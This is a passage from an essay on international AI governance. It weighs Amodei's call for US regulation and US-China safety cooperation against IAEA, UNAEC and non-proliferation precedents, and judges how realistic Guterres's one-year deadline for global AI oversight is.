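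Amodei also has an interest in the outcome, since the law would bind Anthropic's competitors. That doesn't make the proposal wrong. The twelve countries that drafted the IAEA's Statute gave themselves most of the lasting seats on its Board, and the agency is still working. But Amodei's interest does give other companies and members of Congress a reason for suspicion, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception outside Anthropic as "chilly".

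Amodei wants the United States to cooperate with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on selling China advanced chips. His position is uncomfortably close to the American one of 1946, which asked the Soviet Union to accept controls while the United States kept its lead. Boudreaux and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals won't regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. They think the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after each superpower could destroy the other, which gave both a reason to stop the weapons spreading further. They consider a comparable agreement on AI unlikely until the major powers share some idea of what a stable balance would look like.

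Amodei could reply that chips are not bombs, and that China might accept safety measures for its own protection regardless of what the United States sells it. A channel for reporting accidents is a plausible example, because both countries would benefit immediately. A limit on training would be harder to agree on, because the country that was behind would be agreeing to stay behind.

Guterres has set the most ambitious timetable. On 23 November 2026 he called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The IAEA's Statute entered into force 1,329 days after Eisenhower's speech, so governments would have to work more than three times as fast to meet his deadline. A deadline can also do harm, as the UNAEC's did in 1946 when it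 cut short discussion of the transition to full control.

The General Assembly created the UNAEC 171 days after Hiroshima, with a short resolution that named the subjects to negotiate and left the hard questions open. Governments could probably create a similar body for AI within a year, by November 2027. They are much less likely to have inspectors at work by then, given that the IAEA adopted its first safeguards rules four years after it was founded, and those rules covered only small reactors.
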